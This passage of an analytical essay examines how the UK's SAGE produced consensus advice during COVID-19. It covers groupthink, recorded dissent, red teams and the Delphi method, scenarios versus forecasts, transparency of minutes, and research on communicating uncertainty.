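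Groups with directive leaders generally discussed fewer facts and solutions. When a leader announced a preferred solution early, the group tended to accept it, although members agreed with it less in private. In another experiment, groups that had to be unanimous made worse decisions than groups that could decide by majority.

These experiments may underestimate the problem, since students who have just met and will part in an hour are unlike a president's inner circle. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, thought earlier experiments had given the theory "only weak support". They gave some groups a shared label and threatened their members' self-esteem. These groups made poor decisions, but so did groups with neither the label nor the threat, which the theory does not explain.

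Groupthink theory as a whole has done poorly, but some of its practical advice has held up: a chair should not give an opinion first, and a group should have a procedure for examining alternatives.

### Other reasons why experts agree

Experts can make the same mistake without putting any pressure on each other. They may all be using the same faulty data. Suppose each of *n* experts makes an estimate whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

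σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

If experts' errors are independent, averaging ten estimates cuts the variance to a tenth of that of a single estimate. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the variance falls only to 55%. That is a smaller reduction than averaging two independent estimates would give, and adding another ninety experts would hardly help. In March 2020 SAGE's modellers relied on much the same hospital data, with the same delay of five to seven days, so they could all have underestimated the epidemic even if they had worked separately.

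Shared training also makes agreement more likely. Specialists who have spent their careers on influenza are likely to start from the same assumptions about a new respiratory virus. Competent advisers may also agree because the available evidence points to one answer, which later evidence overturns. In that case their reasoning was sound, though they should have said how weak the evidence was.

Encouraging dissent helps when members of an advisory body are hiding their doubts. It does little about a delay in hospital records, which only better data will fix. If the members all have similar training, the body needs people from other fields or countries.

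### How SAGE produces one statement

Deirdre Hine asked for a "unified, rounded statement of scientific advice" in her 2010 swine flu review, which led to SAGE's consensus statements. The word "rounded" suggests she wanted ministers to see the uncertainty as well as the conclusion.

In 2020, scientists reached much of their agreement before SAGE met. Modelling teams from Imperial, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, Warwick, Exeter and elsewhere compared their results at SPI-M-O and challenged one another. A co-chair then took the group's consensus to SAGE. Angela McLean, who attended 89 SAGE meetings and became co-chair of SPI-M-O during the pandemic, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that her job at SAGE was to listen to other people's evidence and challenge it as any scientist would.

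McLean also told the inquiry that a consensus is "not the same as reaching a compromise view". For example, if one team estimates that each infected person infects two others and another estimates three, a compromise would be 2.5. A consensus might be that the number lies between two and three, that the hospital data fit the higher figure better, and that another week of data should settle it. Whitty said the aim was a central view, with the spread of opinion around it where necessary.

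Graham Medley, the other co-chair of SPI-M-O, estimated that reaching consensus delayed advice by "at most two calendar days". Hallett thought the delay was worthwhile. In the fast growth of March 2020, two days could mean 60 per cent more cases, so the delay was justified only if the agreed advice was clearly better or if Vallance and Whitty had already warned ministers in person.

Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh who took part in SPI-M-O, told the inquiry that SAGE and its sub-groups put too much emphasis on consensus and too little on minority views. He argued that a single view gives ministers too few options and steers policy down one route. He also said that minority views did not always reach ministers, and that reporting what was in effect the majority view may have given an impression of groupthink.

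Jonathan Van-Tam gave the best argument for the consensus method. He said that if Vallance and Whitty offered a prime minister a range of opinions, the prime minister would inevitably ask which one to listen to. The decision would then rest on one person's view instead of one that many people had discussed and tested. Vallance's notes support him. On 22 July 2020 Vallance wrote that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". A prime minister who struggled with that could hardly choose between rival epidemic models.

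Van-Tam explained why ministers need a recommended view, but his argument does not justify leaving the alternatives out of the minutes. A minister can read a central conclusion followed by two sentences on who disagreed and what would follow if they were right. Advisory groups in Scotland and Wales said when they could not reach consensus.

Whitty accepted that omitting minority views was a potential weakness. He pointed out that ministers also had the oral briefings, and that departmental observers heard the full debate and could challenge the minutes. Hallett found it unclear whether observers generally felt able to do so. She concluded that the consensus method worked on balance, and that recording every variant of opinion would have caused much longer delays. She still wanted future minutes to give the group's level of confidence, explain the causes of uncertainty and provide a range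 of options.

### Did SAGE suffer from groupthink in early 2020?

Janis's criteria allow a rough test of SAGE between January and March 2020.

| Condition, symptom or defect | Evidence about SAGE |
|---|---|
| Cohesion | Unclear. Many participants knew each other, but attendance changed from meeting to meeting |
| Isolation from outsiders | Partly present. Almost all participants worked at UK institutions |
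| Stress | Present |
| Illusion of invulnerability | Absent. Scientists were working with a scenario of more than half a million deaths |
| Self-censorship | Partly present. Modellers spent little time on lockdown because they doubted ministers would accept it |
| Pressure on doubters, or mindguards | No clear evidence |
| Few options considered | Present |
| Failure to reconsider | Largely absent. SAGE changed its advice in mid-March |

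This falls well short of Janis's requirement that practically all the symptoms of groupthink be present. But the evidence is incomplete because SAGE's minutes left out dissent. Minutes from a meeting where everyone really agreed could look the same as minutes from one where doubters kept quiet.

On 10 March Neil Ferguson emailed Ben Warner, an adviser in Downing Street, a paper from Imperial on when to introduce restrictions, and was extremely keen for the prime minister to see it. According to the lead counsel at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson confirmed that he would not have sent it had he been satisfied that SAGE's communications with the government properly reflected his views. His reason for sending it supports Woolhouse's complaint that minority views got lost. The email also weakens the charge of groupthink, since someone influenced by groupthink would have come to dismiss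 his own doubts.

The best example of a shared assumption that nobody questioned enough was the belief that people would tire of restrictions. The House of Commons' *Coronavirus* (2021), a joint report by the health and science committees, traces this belief through the government. Whitty warned at a press conference on 9 March that people might tire if restrictions began too early. The next day SAGE said that the public had to be able to follow measures over long periods. Matt Hancock recalled clear advice that people would put up with a lockdown only for a limited time.

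People complied with the lockdown far better than expected. The MPs thought the assumption of lower compliance had not been unreasonable beforehand, since the country had no experience of such restrictions. SAGE dropped the assumption within a week, but the delay did great harm. On 16 March it agreed to base its advice on the health service's needs and modelling results, rather than on the limited evidence about compliance.

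The lack of foreign participants is another weakness. The MPs counted 87 people who had attended at least one SAGE meeting by August 2021, leaving out Demis Hassabis because he attended in a personal capacity. All but one came from UK institutions, and the exception was from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control. Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, told MPs that SAGE should have asked scientists in East Asia what was coming. British scientists work with colleagues abroad, so a list of employers overstates their isolation. But someone who had just helped suppress an outbreak in Taiwan or South Korea might have made SAGE take suppression more seriously in February.

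Ministers could also have challenged the advice. In April 2020 the Nobel laureates Paul Nurse and Peter Ratcliffe wrote to Hancock about testing and asymptomatic spread. They received no substantive reply until July, when one came from a correspondence clerk. Their dissent achieved very little, with nobody in the department responsible for answering it.

### Three official verdicts

Parliament and the public inquiry have reached three conclusions that seem to conflict.

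| | MPs' joint report, October 2021 | Inquiry's Module 1, July 2024 | Inquiry's Module 2, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Mainly the first months of 2020 | The years before the pandemic | The pandemic itself |
| People | Official scientific advisers and the government | Officials, experts and ministers responsible for preparedness | SAGE and similar groups in the devolved nations |
| Subject | Managing the spread of the virus instead of stopping it | The belief that the UK was well prepared | How scientists agreed their advice |
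| Verdict | A "degree of groupthink" | Groupthink was partly to blame | The consensus method was effective on balance |

The MPs inferred groupthink from the agreement between official scientific advisers and the government on the early strategy. This is weak evidence, because a government that accepts its scientists' advice will agree with them whether the advice is good or bad. The MPs' finding that the advisory system lacked structured challenge is more useful, and does not depend on whether groupthink occurred.

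In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, Hallett found that officials across the UK wrongly agreed that the country was ready for a pandemic and that planning for influenza would be enough. They had also given too little thought to measures such as lockdowns. She attributed this at least partly to groupthink, which she defined as the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. This definition is much looser than Janis's and covers almost any shared habit of mind. Hallett also recognised that the word by itself describes an outcome but does not explain it.

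Some of the inquiry's evidence supports an explanation other than groupthink. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on NERVTAG, said its members had not thought enough "outside the box" because ministers and officials had filled their agendas. Horby, NERVTAG's chair, said the committee was not expected to consider anything beyond its commissions. A committee that spends every meeting on influenza will overlook other viruses even if its members argue constantly. The UK also had outside reassurance from the Global Health Security Index, an international ranking that in 2019 placed it second in the world for preparedness and first for rapid response.

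Many witnesses blamed groupthink, including the former prime minister David Cameron, the former chancellor George Osborne and Whitty. Jenny Harries, head of the UK Health Security Agency, and Claas Kirchhelle, one of the inquiry's expert witnesses, rejected the idea. Former ministers had a reason to favour an explanation that spreads the blame. Jeremy Hunt, who also cited groupthink, was health secretary from 2012 to 2018 and later chaired one of the two committees behind the MPs' report. But he accepted that he and his colleagues had put far too little effort into challenging the consensus. Hallett held everyone involved partly responsible, but mainly blamed the organisations' leaders.

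Her two verdicts are compatible because they concern different tasks. In the earlier report she wanted to end a "culture of consensus" in planning for emergencies, when ministers have time to examine rival options. She accepted that competing scientific views might be unhelpful once an emergency had begun. In the later report she judged how SAGE worked during an emergency. Whitty, Van-Tam, Horby and John Edmunds advised the government both before and during the pandemic.

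The MPs' verdict and the later inquiry verdict overlap more, because both cover SAGE in early 2020. But the MPs judged the strategy, while Hallett judged how SAGE agreed on and wrote its advice. That method could have served ministers well over two years and still failed them in the first eight weeks, when the data were worst and it would have been most valuable for them to hear any suppressed doubts.

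### Confidence ratings and recorded dissent

SAGE recorded how confident it was in a finding in some of its minutes, but not in most. Whitty told the inquiry that SAGE should have used the terms "high confidence" and "low confidence" more thoroughly from the beginning. On 16 March 2020, for example, SAGE could have attached low confidence to its estimate that cases were doubling every five to six days. Hospital planners might then have also prepared for cases doubling every three days.

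Confidence is different from probability. A scientist may be highly confident that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but have little confidence in an estimate that there is a 50 per cent chance that schools drive an epidemic. Minutes should therefore give both where they can, preferably with numbers. David Budescu and colleagues (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested how 223 volunteers understood phrases such as "very likely". The volunteers took the phrases to be less extreme than the climate scientists intended, even when given the official definitions. Putting a numerical range beside the phrase reduced the misunderstanding.

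Experts also have to know how uncertain they should be. In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public for *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021). Each person made four predictions about the pandemic up to the end of the year, each with a range they thought had a 75 per cent chance of containing the right answer. Well-judged ranges would have contained the right answer three times out of four. The experts' ranges did so 1.8 times on average, and the public did considerably worse. The experts' median prediction for UK deaths was 30,000, but about 75,000 people died.

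These experts included statisticians and epidemiologists but did not represent SAGE, and a prediction for December depended on what governments did in the meantime. Even so, ministers should probably assume that an expert's range is too narrow. Advisers can improve by checking their past forecasts against what happened and widening their ranges if outcomes fall outside them too often.

Recording dissent would help ministers see alternatives, though the experimental evidence is indirect. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 three-person groups a hiring problem. Each member had only part of the information, so a group could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members knew. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups whose members initially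 disagreed did better, even when none of them had preferred the best candidate. The disagreement seems to have made them share and examine more information.

Requiring an advisory body to report dissent gives its members a reason to look for it. To save time, the body could record a minority view only when it would change the answer to the question ministers have asked, and include the evidence that would settle the disagreement. In March 2020, this rule would have covered a modeller who believed the government had to act a week sooner, but not one who preferred a slightly different estimate of the death rate. The minutes could omit names, since some advisers had already received threats.

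Ministers can also ask officials to voice dissent. Hunt told the inquiry that when he became foreign secretary, he learned that William Hague, a predecessor, had instructed officials to tell him whenever they disagreed.

### Red teams and the Delphi method

A red team looks for weaknesses in other people's plans. Hallett recommended in her first report that all four UK governments use red teams from outside government and the civil service to challenge their emergency preparations. She wanted the teams to include subject specialists and people from other fields who are good at critical thinking. The Ministry of Defence had published guidance on red teams as early as 2010. Groups that challenged the national risk assessments already did some of this work, but at least one of them had little say over what it examined.

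Experiments have mostly tested a simpler version, the devil's advocate, in which one person or part of a group argues against the favoured plan. *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, 1986) compared methods using business students. Groups that used a devil's advocate or debated two opposing plans made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. But members of the consensus groups were happier with the result and more willing to work together again, which matters when a body has to meet 105 times.

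People may discount an objection if they know somebody is only playing a role. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001) that a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than one who had been asked to disagree. Governments should therefore choose some red team members who already doubt the plan.

Johnson tried something similar on 20 September 2020, when he heard from scientists who disagreed with the prevailing advice and from Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. The next day SAGE proposed a short lockdown, which the government did not adopt. It is unclear how much the meeting affected that decision, but the episode shows the risk Van-Tam described, that a prime minister can hear competing experts and pick the answer he prefers. A red team's written criticisms, with SAGE's replies, would have helped him more to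 judge who was right.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation in California developed during the Cold War, lets experts influence one another without meeting. In a typical exercise:

1. A facilitator asks each expert for a private estimate and the reasons for it.
2. The facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and arguments.
3. The experts revise their estimates, again in private.
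4. After two or more rounds, the facilitator reports the median and the remaining spread.

In the Delphi technique, members give their estimates anonymously, so nobody can defer to the chair. Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999) reviewed experiments on the technique in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi outperformed a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, did worse in two and tied in two. It outperformed ordinary discussion groups in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two. They found no consistent evidence that it was better than other structured methods. Many of the studies used students answering general knowledge questions, so the size of the benefit for epidemiologists is uncertain.

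The Delphi method suits numerical questions, such as how fast cases are doubling, and experts could complete two rounds online in a day. It is less useful for deciding which questions to ask. It also cannot remove an error that all the experts share. If they used the same data, the median of their estimates may look more reliable than it is.

SPI-M-O later combined separate judgements in a different way. Several teams estimated the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, and statisticians pooled the results. Thomas Maishman and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Statistical methods used to combine the effective reproduction number, R(t), and other related measures of COVID-19 in the UK*. The method accounts for both the uncertainty within each model and the differences between models, so disagreement among the teams widens the published range.

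### Forecasts and scenarios

Combining models also improved forecasts. *Short-term forecasts to inform the response to the Covid-19 epidemic in the UK* (Sebastian Funk and colleagues, 2020) evaluated forecasts from late March to mid-July 2020. In most cases the individual models did better than an assumption of no change. The combined forecasts were about as good as the best single model, which is valuable because nobody knows in advance which model will be best.

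American results were similar. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer et al., 2022) compared 27 models that regularly forecast deaths. Only two-thirds were more accurate than a naive baseline. Errors were three to five times larger at 20 weeks than at one week, largely because people's behaviour and government policy had more time to change. These results support using models to plan hospital beds for the next fortnight, but not to predict the epidemic's state five months ahead.

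Beyond a few weeks, modellers mostly produce scenarios, which describe what would happen under given conditions, rather than forecasts of what will happen. One kind, the reasonable worst-case scenario, is an estimate of the worst that could realistically happen without countermeasures. It should not come true if the government then introduces them.

Ministers and the public often mistook scenarios for predictions. In autumn 2020 modellers drew up draft reasonable worst-case scenarios, which the government used publicly to help justify England's second lockdown. At a press conference on 31 October, officials showed one curve that reached about 4,000 deaths a day in December if the government took no further action. Deaths never came close to that number, and newspapers and politicians accused the modellers of making a bad prediction. Ferguson told the inquiry that critics cast modellers as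 "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers".

Much of this criticism was unfair, because the lockdown changed the conditions on which the curve depended. But critics rightly pointed out that the same curve showed about 1,000 deaths a day by the beginning of November, before the new lockdown could have had any effect, when the actual number was roughly 300. Nobody can check what would have happened in December without a lockdown, but officials could have checked the part of the scenario that had already passed, and should have done so before showing the country an outdated curve.

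A similar misunderstanding had arisen in 2009, when the reasonable worst case for swine flu was 65,000 deaths in the UK and fewer than 500 people died. Hallett recommended that ministers and officials, including those responsible for communications, take a short course on scientific and modelling concepts at the start of an emergency. Modellers could reduce the confusion sooner by printing a scenario's assumptions on the chart, adding the latest real figures, and showing beside it a forecast of what they actually expect.

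## Transparency: what is published and when

For the first four months of the pandemic, people outside government could not read SAGE's consensus statements or find out whether anyone had disagreed with them. The government published the minutes on 29 May 2020, 67 days after it announced the lockdown.

People who ask for "transparency" may want any of seven things, and a government can release some without the others.

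| What a government can publish | Main benefit | Main risk | SAGE's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers' names | Outsiders can spot missing expertise | Threats and lobbying | 4 May 2020 |
| Advisers' interests | Readers can look for bias | Intrusion that deters some experts | January 2021 |
| Evidence papers | Other scientists can find errors | Readers may take early drafts for settled findings | From 20 March 2020 |
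| Minutes | Readers can follow the group's reasoning | More guarded discussion | 29 May 2020 |
| Dissent | Readers can judge how firm the agreement is | Politicians may pick the view they prefer | Rarely in the minutes |
| The advice itself | Voters can compare it with the decision | Pressure on ministers before they have decided | In the minutes |
| The government's reasons | Voters can judge the decision | Less room for ministers to change their minds | Press conferences, but no routine publication |

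Publishing evidence papers has a large benefit and little risk. A modeller at another university can find an error in a published paper within days, and few papers on hospital admissions endanger anyone. Deciding whether to publish members' names is harder. A list of names lets readers see, for example, that the body has no care home specialist, but it could also expose members to threats.

### How SAGE's papers came out

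SAGE used to publish its minutes only after an emergency had ended. That delay mattered little for the Toddbrook reservoir, but in the COVID-19 pandemic it would have kept the minutes secret until 2022.

The Cabinet Office decided whether to publish, and Hallett credits Vallance with starting the process that changed the practice. The first papers appeared on 20 March 2020, three days before the lockdown, and a second batch followed on 30 March. Greg Clark, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked for the names and affiliations of everyone who had attended SAGE. Vallance's reply of 4 April, *Composition of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) and subgroups* (2020), gave the dates of meetings and the size of each sub-group but no names. He promised to release the names and minutes once SAGE stopped meeting about the emergency. In a letter on 23 April, Vallance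 and Whitty (2020) told the committee to expect batches of evidence papers roughly once a month.

The next day the *Guardian* named 23 people who had attended SAGE. According to The BMJ's *Covid-19* (2020), 21 were scientists and two were political advisers from Downing Street, one of them Dominic Cummings. On 27 April Vallance said that the government would release some names soon (Horti, 2020, *Government's scientific advisory group to publish names of some members "shortly"*). He also told journalists that at least four people from Public Health England came to every meeting, but this did not satisfy public health specialists who thought SAGE had too few people from their field. If the names had been published earlier, they could have made that argument in February, when there was more time to invite others.

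On 4 May the government published the names of participants who had agreed to be named, and on 29 May it published all the minutes to date. After that it normally released minutes and papers within two weeks of each meeting, except when ministers were still considering the policy or when publication would endanger national security.

Under the same two-week rule, the minutes of the 16 March meeting could have appeared as late as 30 March, a week after the lockdown. In a fast epidemic, minutes published that late help outsiders correct the next decision but usually come too late to affect the current one.

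The other UK governments varied widely in how much they published. Wales published nearly all its technical advisory groups' documents from May 2020, including almost 80 reports on particular subjects. Rob Orford admitted that the minutes were "not perfect", because the secretariat was overworked and lacked specialist training. Scotland's group published short summaries from the start but no full minutes until 2 November, and it published its advice to ministers only twice. In Northern Ireland, the Strategic Intelligence Group's minutes were not shared with the public or with the Executive, whose ministers had to make the decisions.

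### The case for secrecy

In his letter of 4 April, Vallance gave several reasons for withholding the names. The government's advisers on protective security had recommended it, and COBR, which SAGE serves, does not normally disclose who attends. Secrecy would help to keep the scientists safe and protect them from lobbying that might make their advice less impartial. Vallance later told the inquiry that ministers' need for confidentiality while they considered their options had also been a concern.

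Several advisers later received death threats. Whitty told the inquiry that governments should publish scientific advice by default, but that naming advisers could do more harm than good if it led to attacks on their families or deterred the best scientists from serving. However, SAGE let participants say publicly that they had attended, so withholding names did little to protect the best-known scientists. A newspaper also obtained 23 names without the government's help. It would be safer to plan for disclosure by giving advisers security advice before naming them, letting anyone at particular risk stay anonymous, and publishing everyone's field of expertise.

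Preventing lobbying is a weaker reason to keep members' names secret, because a company that wants to influence the epidemiologists who advise the government can usually work out who they are. Secrecy also hid political advisers' attendance at SAGE meetings, which worried outsiders more than lobbying did.

Ministers need some time to consider options in private. In March 2020, Italian newspapers obtained a draft decree closing off Lombardy, and people rushed to leave Milan before it took effect. Publishing the minutes of a SAGE discussion about locking down London might have had a similar result. But this risk justifies a delay of only days or perhaps weeks, and only for advice on measures that ministers have yet to announce, not for papers on matters such as how long the virus survives on a door handle.

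By July 2020 both of SAGE's co-chairs regretted not releasing its minutes and papers sooner. Vallance told a House of Lords committee that "we definitely made a mistake early on", and Whitty called the delay an error, according to Research Professional News (2020). Vallance said speculation about the papers had been far more exciting than the truth, and he thought people should have been able to see the evidence behind the decisions.

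Neither man had firmly defended secrecy. In their April letter, they called openness a fundamental part of science because it lets others challenge the evidence. The Independent reported Whitty telling MPs that neither objected in principle to naming SAGE's members. The inquiry heard that most participants would also have welcomed publication. The main obstacle seems to have been an inherited rule that needed the Cabinet Office's agreement to change, and a government could change such a rule between emergencies.

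### Independent SAGE

David King, Government Chief Scientific Adviser from 2000 to 2007, responded to the secrecy by setting up a rival group, Independent SAGE, in which about a dozen academics published their own unofficial advice. It held its first official meeting on 4 May 2020, the day the government released the names of SAGE's members. Pressure from MPs and the leak to the *Guardian* are more likely to have prompted the release than Independent SAGE, since Vallance had promised the names a week before the meeting. Some of the group's members have nevertheless emphasised the timing.

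The Citizens' *Independent SAGE* describes the launch as an emergency response to the government's lack of transparency. The Citizens, an activist group founded by the journalist Carole Cadwalladr, gave the scientists media support. The government ended its daily press conferences on 23 June. Three days later, Independent SAGE filled the gap with the first of its weekly online briefings, where its mathematicians presented the latest data and members of the public asked questions.

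The journalist Laurie Clarke (2021) reported in *Covid-19's rebel scientists* that the media had cited the group more than 85,000 times by October 2021. The group's briefings typically had fewer than 2,000 live viewers, and another 10,000 to 20,000 people watched later, so most people must have heard of the group through the press. Christina Pagel, one of the group's mathematicians, thought it got this coverage partly because the government's own advisers were reluctant to give interviews.

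The two groups were rivals, but their advice diverged only very rarely, according to Pagel. The health psychologist Susan Michie belonged to both, and six of the seven members of Independent SAGE's behavioural group also sat on SPI-B.

Some critics objected to Independent SAGE's name. Ian Boyd, a member of SAGE, said it had "almost certainly created confusion", and it may have led some listeners to think the group had official standing. Others objected to its campaigning. In June 2020 the group backed "zero covid", a policy of suppressing the virus until it was eliminated. The statistician David Spiegelhalter argued that scientists can estimate a policy's harms and benefits, but that choosing a policy also requires political judgement. Deenan Pillay, the group's chair, had once agreed but came to think the pandemic had forced science to become political.

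The Citizens made matters worse by posting a promotional video with doctored footage of Johnson, Whitty and Vallance, then removed it after a backlash. In July 2021 members of Independent SAGE signed a letter opposing the end of restrictions in England. It cited the health secretary's statement that cases could reach 100,000 a day, but Clarke put the actual peak at about 45,000. The group replied that people had been more cautious than the rules required. That may be true, but it would mean the signatories had underestimated people's caution.

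Independent SAGE's scientists had protested against official secrecy and answered questions in public every week, but they were less open about their own disagreements. Allyson Pollock, a professor of public health and one of the group's members, declined to endorse its reports on face masks and mass testing and asked to add a note of dissent. The others refused because they wanted to influence policy. Pillay wrote in an email that including minority reports "will significantly reduce our impact". When the group renewed its membership in September 2020, it left Pollock out.

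### Public meetings and recorded votes

At the American vaccine committees' public meetings, outsiders can comment, and VRBPAC's members usually explain their votes.

Committee members opposed the government even when their meetings were broadcast. In August 2021 the White House announced a plan to offer booster vaccinations to all adults from 20 September. On 17 September VRBPAC voted 16 to 2 against approving Pfizer-BioNTech boosters for everyone aged 16 and over. It then unanimously supported them for people aged 65 and over and others at high risk. The following week ACIP voted 9 to 6 against recommending boosters for people whose jobs exposed them to the virus. The CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, overruled that vote within hours. Because the vote was public, everyone could see that the decision was hers and that it went against the advice. In March 2020 nobody outside the British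 government could compare its decisions with the scientific advice it had received.

The votes show that members were still willing to dissent in public, but it is much harder to tell whether they would have said something different in private, because no committee has held the same meeting both ways. An audience may make members prepare more thoroughly, but it may also encourage speeches or discourage basic questions that members would be embarrassed to ask. In the American system, some of the frankest discussion probably takes place earlier, in private working groups. FACA's rule on open meetings does not normally cover working groups that report to a full committee, and ACIP's working groups review evidence privately for months before the committee votes in public.

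SAGE could not simply copy VRBPAC's live broadcasts. VRBPAC considers vaccines whose manufacturers have already applied for authorisation, so broadcasting its meetings reveals no secret plans. A live broadcast of SAGE on 16 March 2020 might have led the public to expect a lockdown before ministers had decided on one or arranged to pay people's wages. SAGE could instead publish its minutes, including any dissent, a few days after each meeting.

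### Does openness cost trust or compliance?

Admitting to uncertainty has only a small effect on public trust when the uncertainty comes with numbers, although officials sometimes fear that people will stop listening to advisers who admit to it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 10,519 people in 12 countries between March and May 2020. All read that about 17 per cent of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. One group also saw a range of 10 to 34 per cent, and another read only that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

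On a seven-point scale, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points and had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and in its producers by 0.12. In a second experiment, with 2,309 people in the UK, a range around estimates of daily deaths had no significant effect on either kind of trust. SAGE could therefore have published the range around its estimated doubling time with little risk to its reputation.

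False certainty can do more harm later than admitting uncertainty. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, showed 328 British adults either a confident or an uncertain government announcement about how well a vaccine worked. Everyone then received conflicting information. People who had read the confident version lost more trust in the government, and their willingness to be vaccinated fell by about a third of a standard deviation more (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56).

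*Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* (Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, 2024) reports a similar result from 2,165 people in December 2020. Giving people a range for a hypothetical vaccine's safety and effectiveness did not make them less willing to take it. When the results later turned out worse than expected but still within the range, having seen the range beforehand partly protected their confidence in the vaccine.

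Disclosing bad news about a vaccine may give people a reason to refuse it. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*. The experiments involved more than 13,000 people, half in Denmark and half in the United States, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but increased their trust.

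Uncertainty about a benefit can have a similar effect on behaviour. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (2025) reports trials in Norway and the United States in which people were less likely to say they would wear glasses to protect against COVID-19 once they learned how uncertain the evidence was. This is a sensible response to weak evidence, and it is a drawback only if the aim is to persuade people rather than inform them.

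More trust does not necessarily lead to more compliance. People who trust scientists are more likely to say they will follow precautions, and Wingen, Posten and Dohle (2025), in *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, tested whether trust is the cause. They showed two groups of German adults ten real statements by COVID-19 scientists. Eight of the statements shown to one group had turned out correct, compared with two of those shown to the other. The first group said they trusted scientists more, but they were no more willing to keep their distance, wear masks or be vaccinated. A few minutes of reading may not have the same effect as years of experience, but officials should not assume that a short-term change in trust will change what people do.

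Visible disagreement among experts is riskier than a numerical range. In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review for Canadian health officials, Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) concluded that people often react badly to it. In one experiment they describe, conflicting research on red meat and cancer reduced trust in scientists. But showing unity can also backfire, because people who already distrust scientists may take it for collusion. Advisory bodies therefore have reason to explain disagreements carefully rather than hide them.

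Hardly any of this research tests what happens when a government publishes a committee's minutes. *Trust and transparency in times of crisis* (Enria, Waterlow and colleagues, 2021) is closer to the situation in Britain. It reports a survey of 9,322 people in April 2020, before SAGE's names and minutes were public. About 42 per cent thought the government always or mostly told the whole truth about the virus. Those who thought it truthful were more likely to approve of its decisions, but people who already liked the government may have been readier to believe it. The researchers also recruited mainly through Facebook, and nearly four-fifths of respondents were women.

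Hallett wrote that transparency builds trust. The experiments support a narrower claim, that reporting numbers honestly rarely damages trust and can protect it when the news gets worse. The case for publishing SAGE's papers depends more on scrutiny than on trust. Few members of the public will read a paper on hospital admissions, but another modeller may find a mistake in it, and a journalist can ask why ministers didn't act on it.

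### Publishing only the science

From the end of May 2020, people could read most of SAGE's advice, but the government did not publish the economic advice that ministers weighed against it. Economic considerations strongly influenced the easing of restrictions in England that summer, including the reduction in the recommended distance between people. Someone relying on the published papers could easily have concluded that ministers received only scientific advice, or that ministers were ignoring that advice for no good reason.

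For example, SAGE proposed a short lockdown on 21 September, and the government released the minutes three weeks later, on 12 October. The leader of the opposition, Keir Starmer, called for such a lockdown the next day. The minutes let the public see that ministers had not taken SAGE's advice, but a briefing for the chancellor that called the proposal "catastrophic" became public only later, through the inquiry. The Treasury had little modelling, but publishing even a few pages of its reasoning would have let economists outside government challenge it.

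Publishing the scientific advice but not the economic advice was unfair to both scientists and ministers. Scientists took the blame for restrictions because people could read only their advice, while ministers who had economic reasons for delay appeared to have none. Some economic advice does need protection, since a forecast that an airline will fail could help cause the failure. But the UK's official budget forecaster regularly publishes gloomy projections for the whole economy, so most economic advice need not be secret.

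### Recommendation 4 and the government's reply

Hallett's fourth recommendation would correct this imbalance. In an emergency affecting the whole of society, the UK and devolved governments should routinely publish technical advice on scientific, economic and social matters as soon as possible, along with the minutes of expert groups. They could withhold material for a good reason, such as national security, personal safety, commercial confidentiality or legal privilege.

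The Cabinet Office agreed in March 2026 that transparency was important, but much of its reply was about guidance for the public rather than what advisers had told ministers. It described a website on preparing for emergencies and scripts of health advice for a national power cut.

On SAGE, the government's reply cited the 2024 guidance, under which the government will publish papers and minutes "as and when appropriate". The Government Office for Science will try to do so as soon as practicable. This commitment is weaker than the office's internal guidance, which, according to Hallett, provides for publication from the outset of an emergency. The government promised to define who is responsible for publishing technical advice but made no specific commitment to publish economic advice.

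The government also kept a broad power to withhold advice. It argued that in an unfamiliar emergency, sharing advice could have "unintended or harmful outcomes". The government of the day would weigh that risk against the nature of the emergency, the maturity of the advice and public opinion.

Publishing a paper on how a nerve agent spreads might help an attacker, and an early warning of food shortages might empty the shops. Hallett's exceptions already allow for such harms, because they cover national security and personal safety and her list was not exhaustive. The government's additional tests are much looser. Immaturity could have been grounds for withholding nearly all of SAGE's advice in February 2020, when it most needed checking by outsiders. The reference to public opinion is worse, because ministers could use it to withhold advice that would make their own decision unpopular.

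A published list of withheld documents would limit this discretion without revealing their contents. It could give each document's date and general subject, the reason for withholding it, and when officials will reconsider. By the end of February 2020, such a list would have included the minutes of 11 SAGE meetings, and MPs could have asked about them before Johnson chaired his first COBR meeting on the virus.

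## Where advising ends and deciding begins

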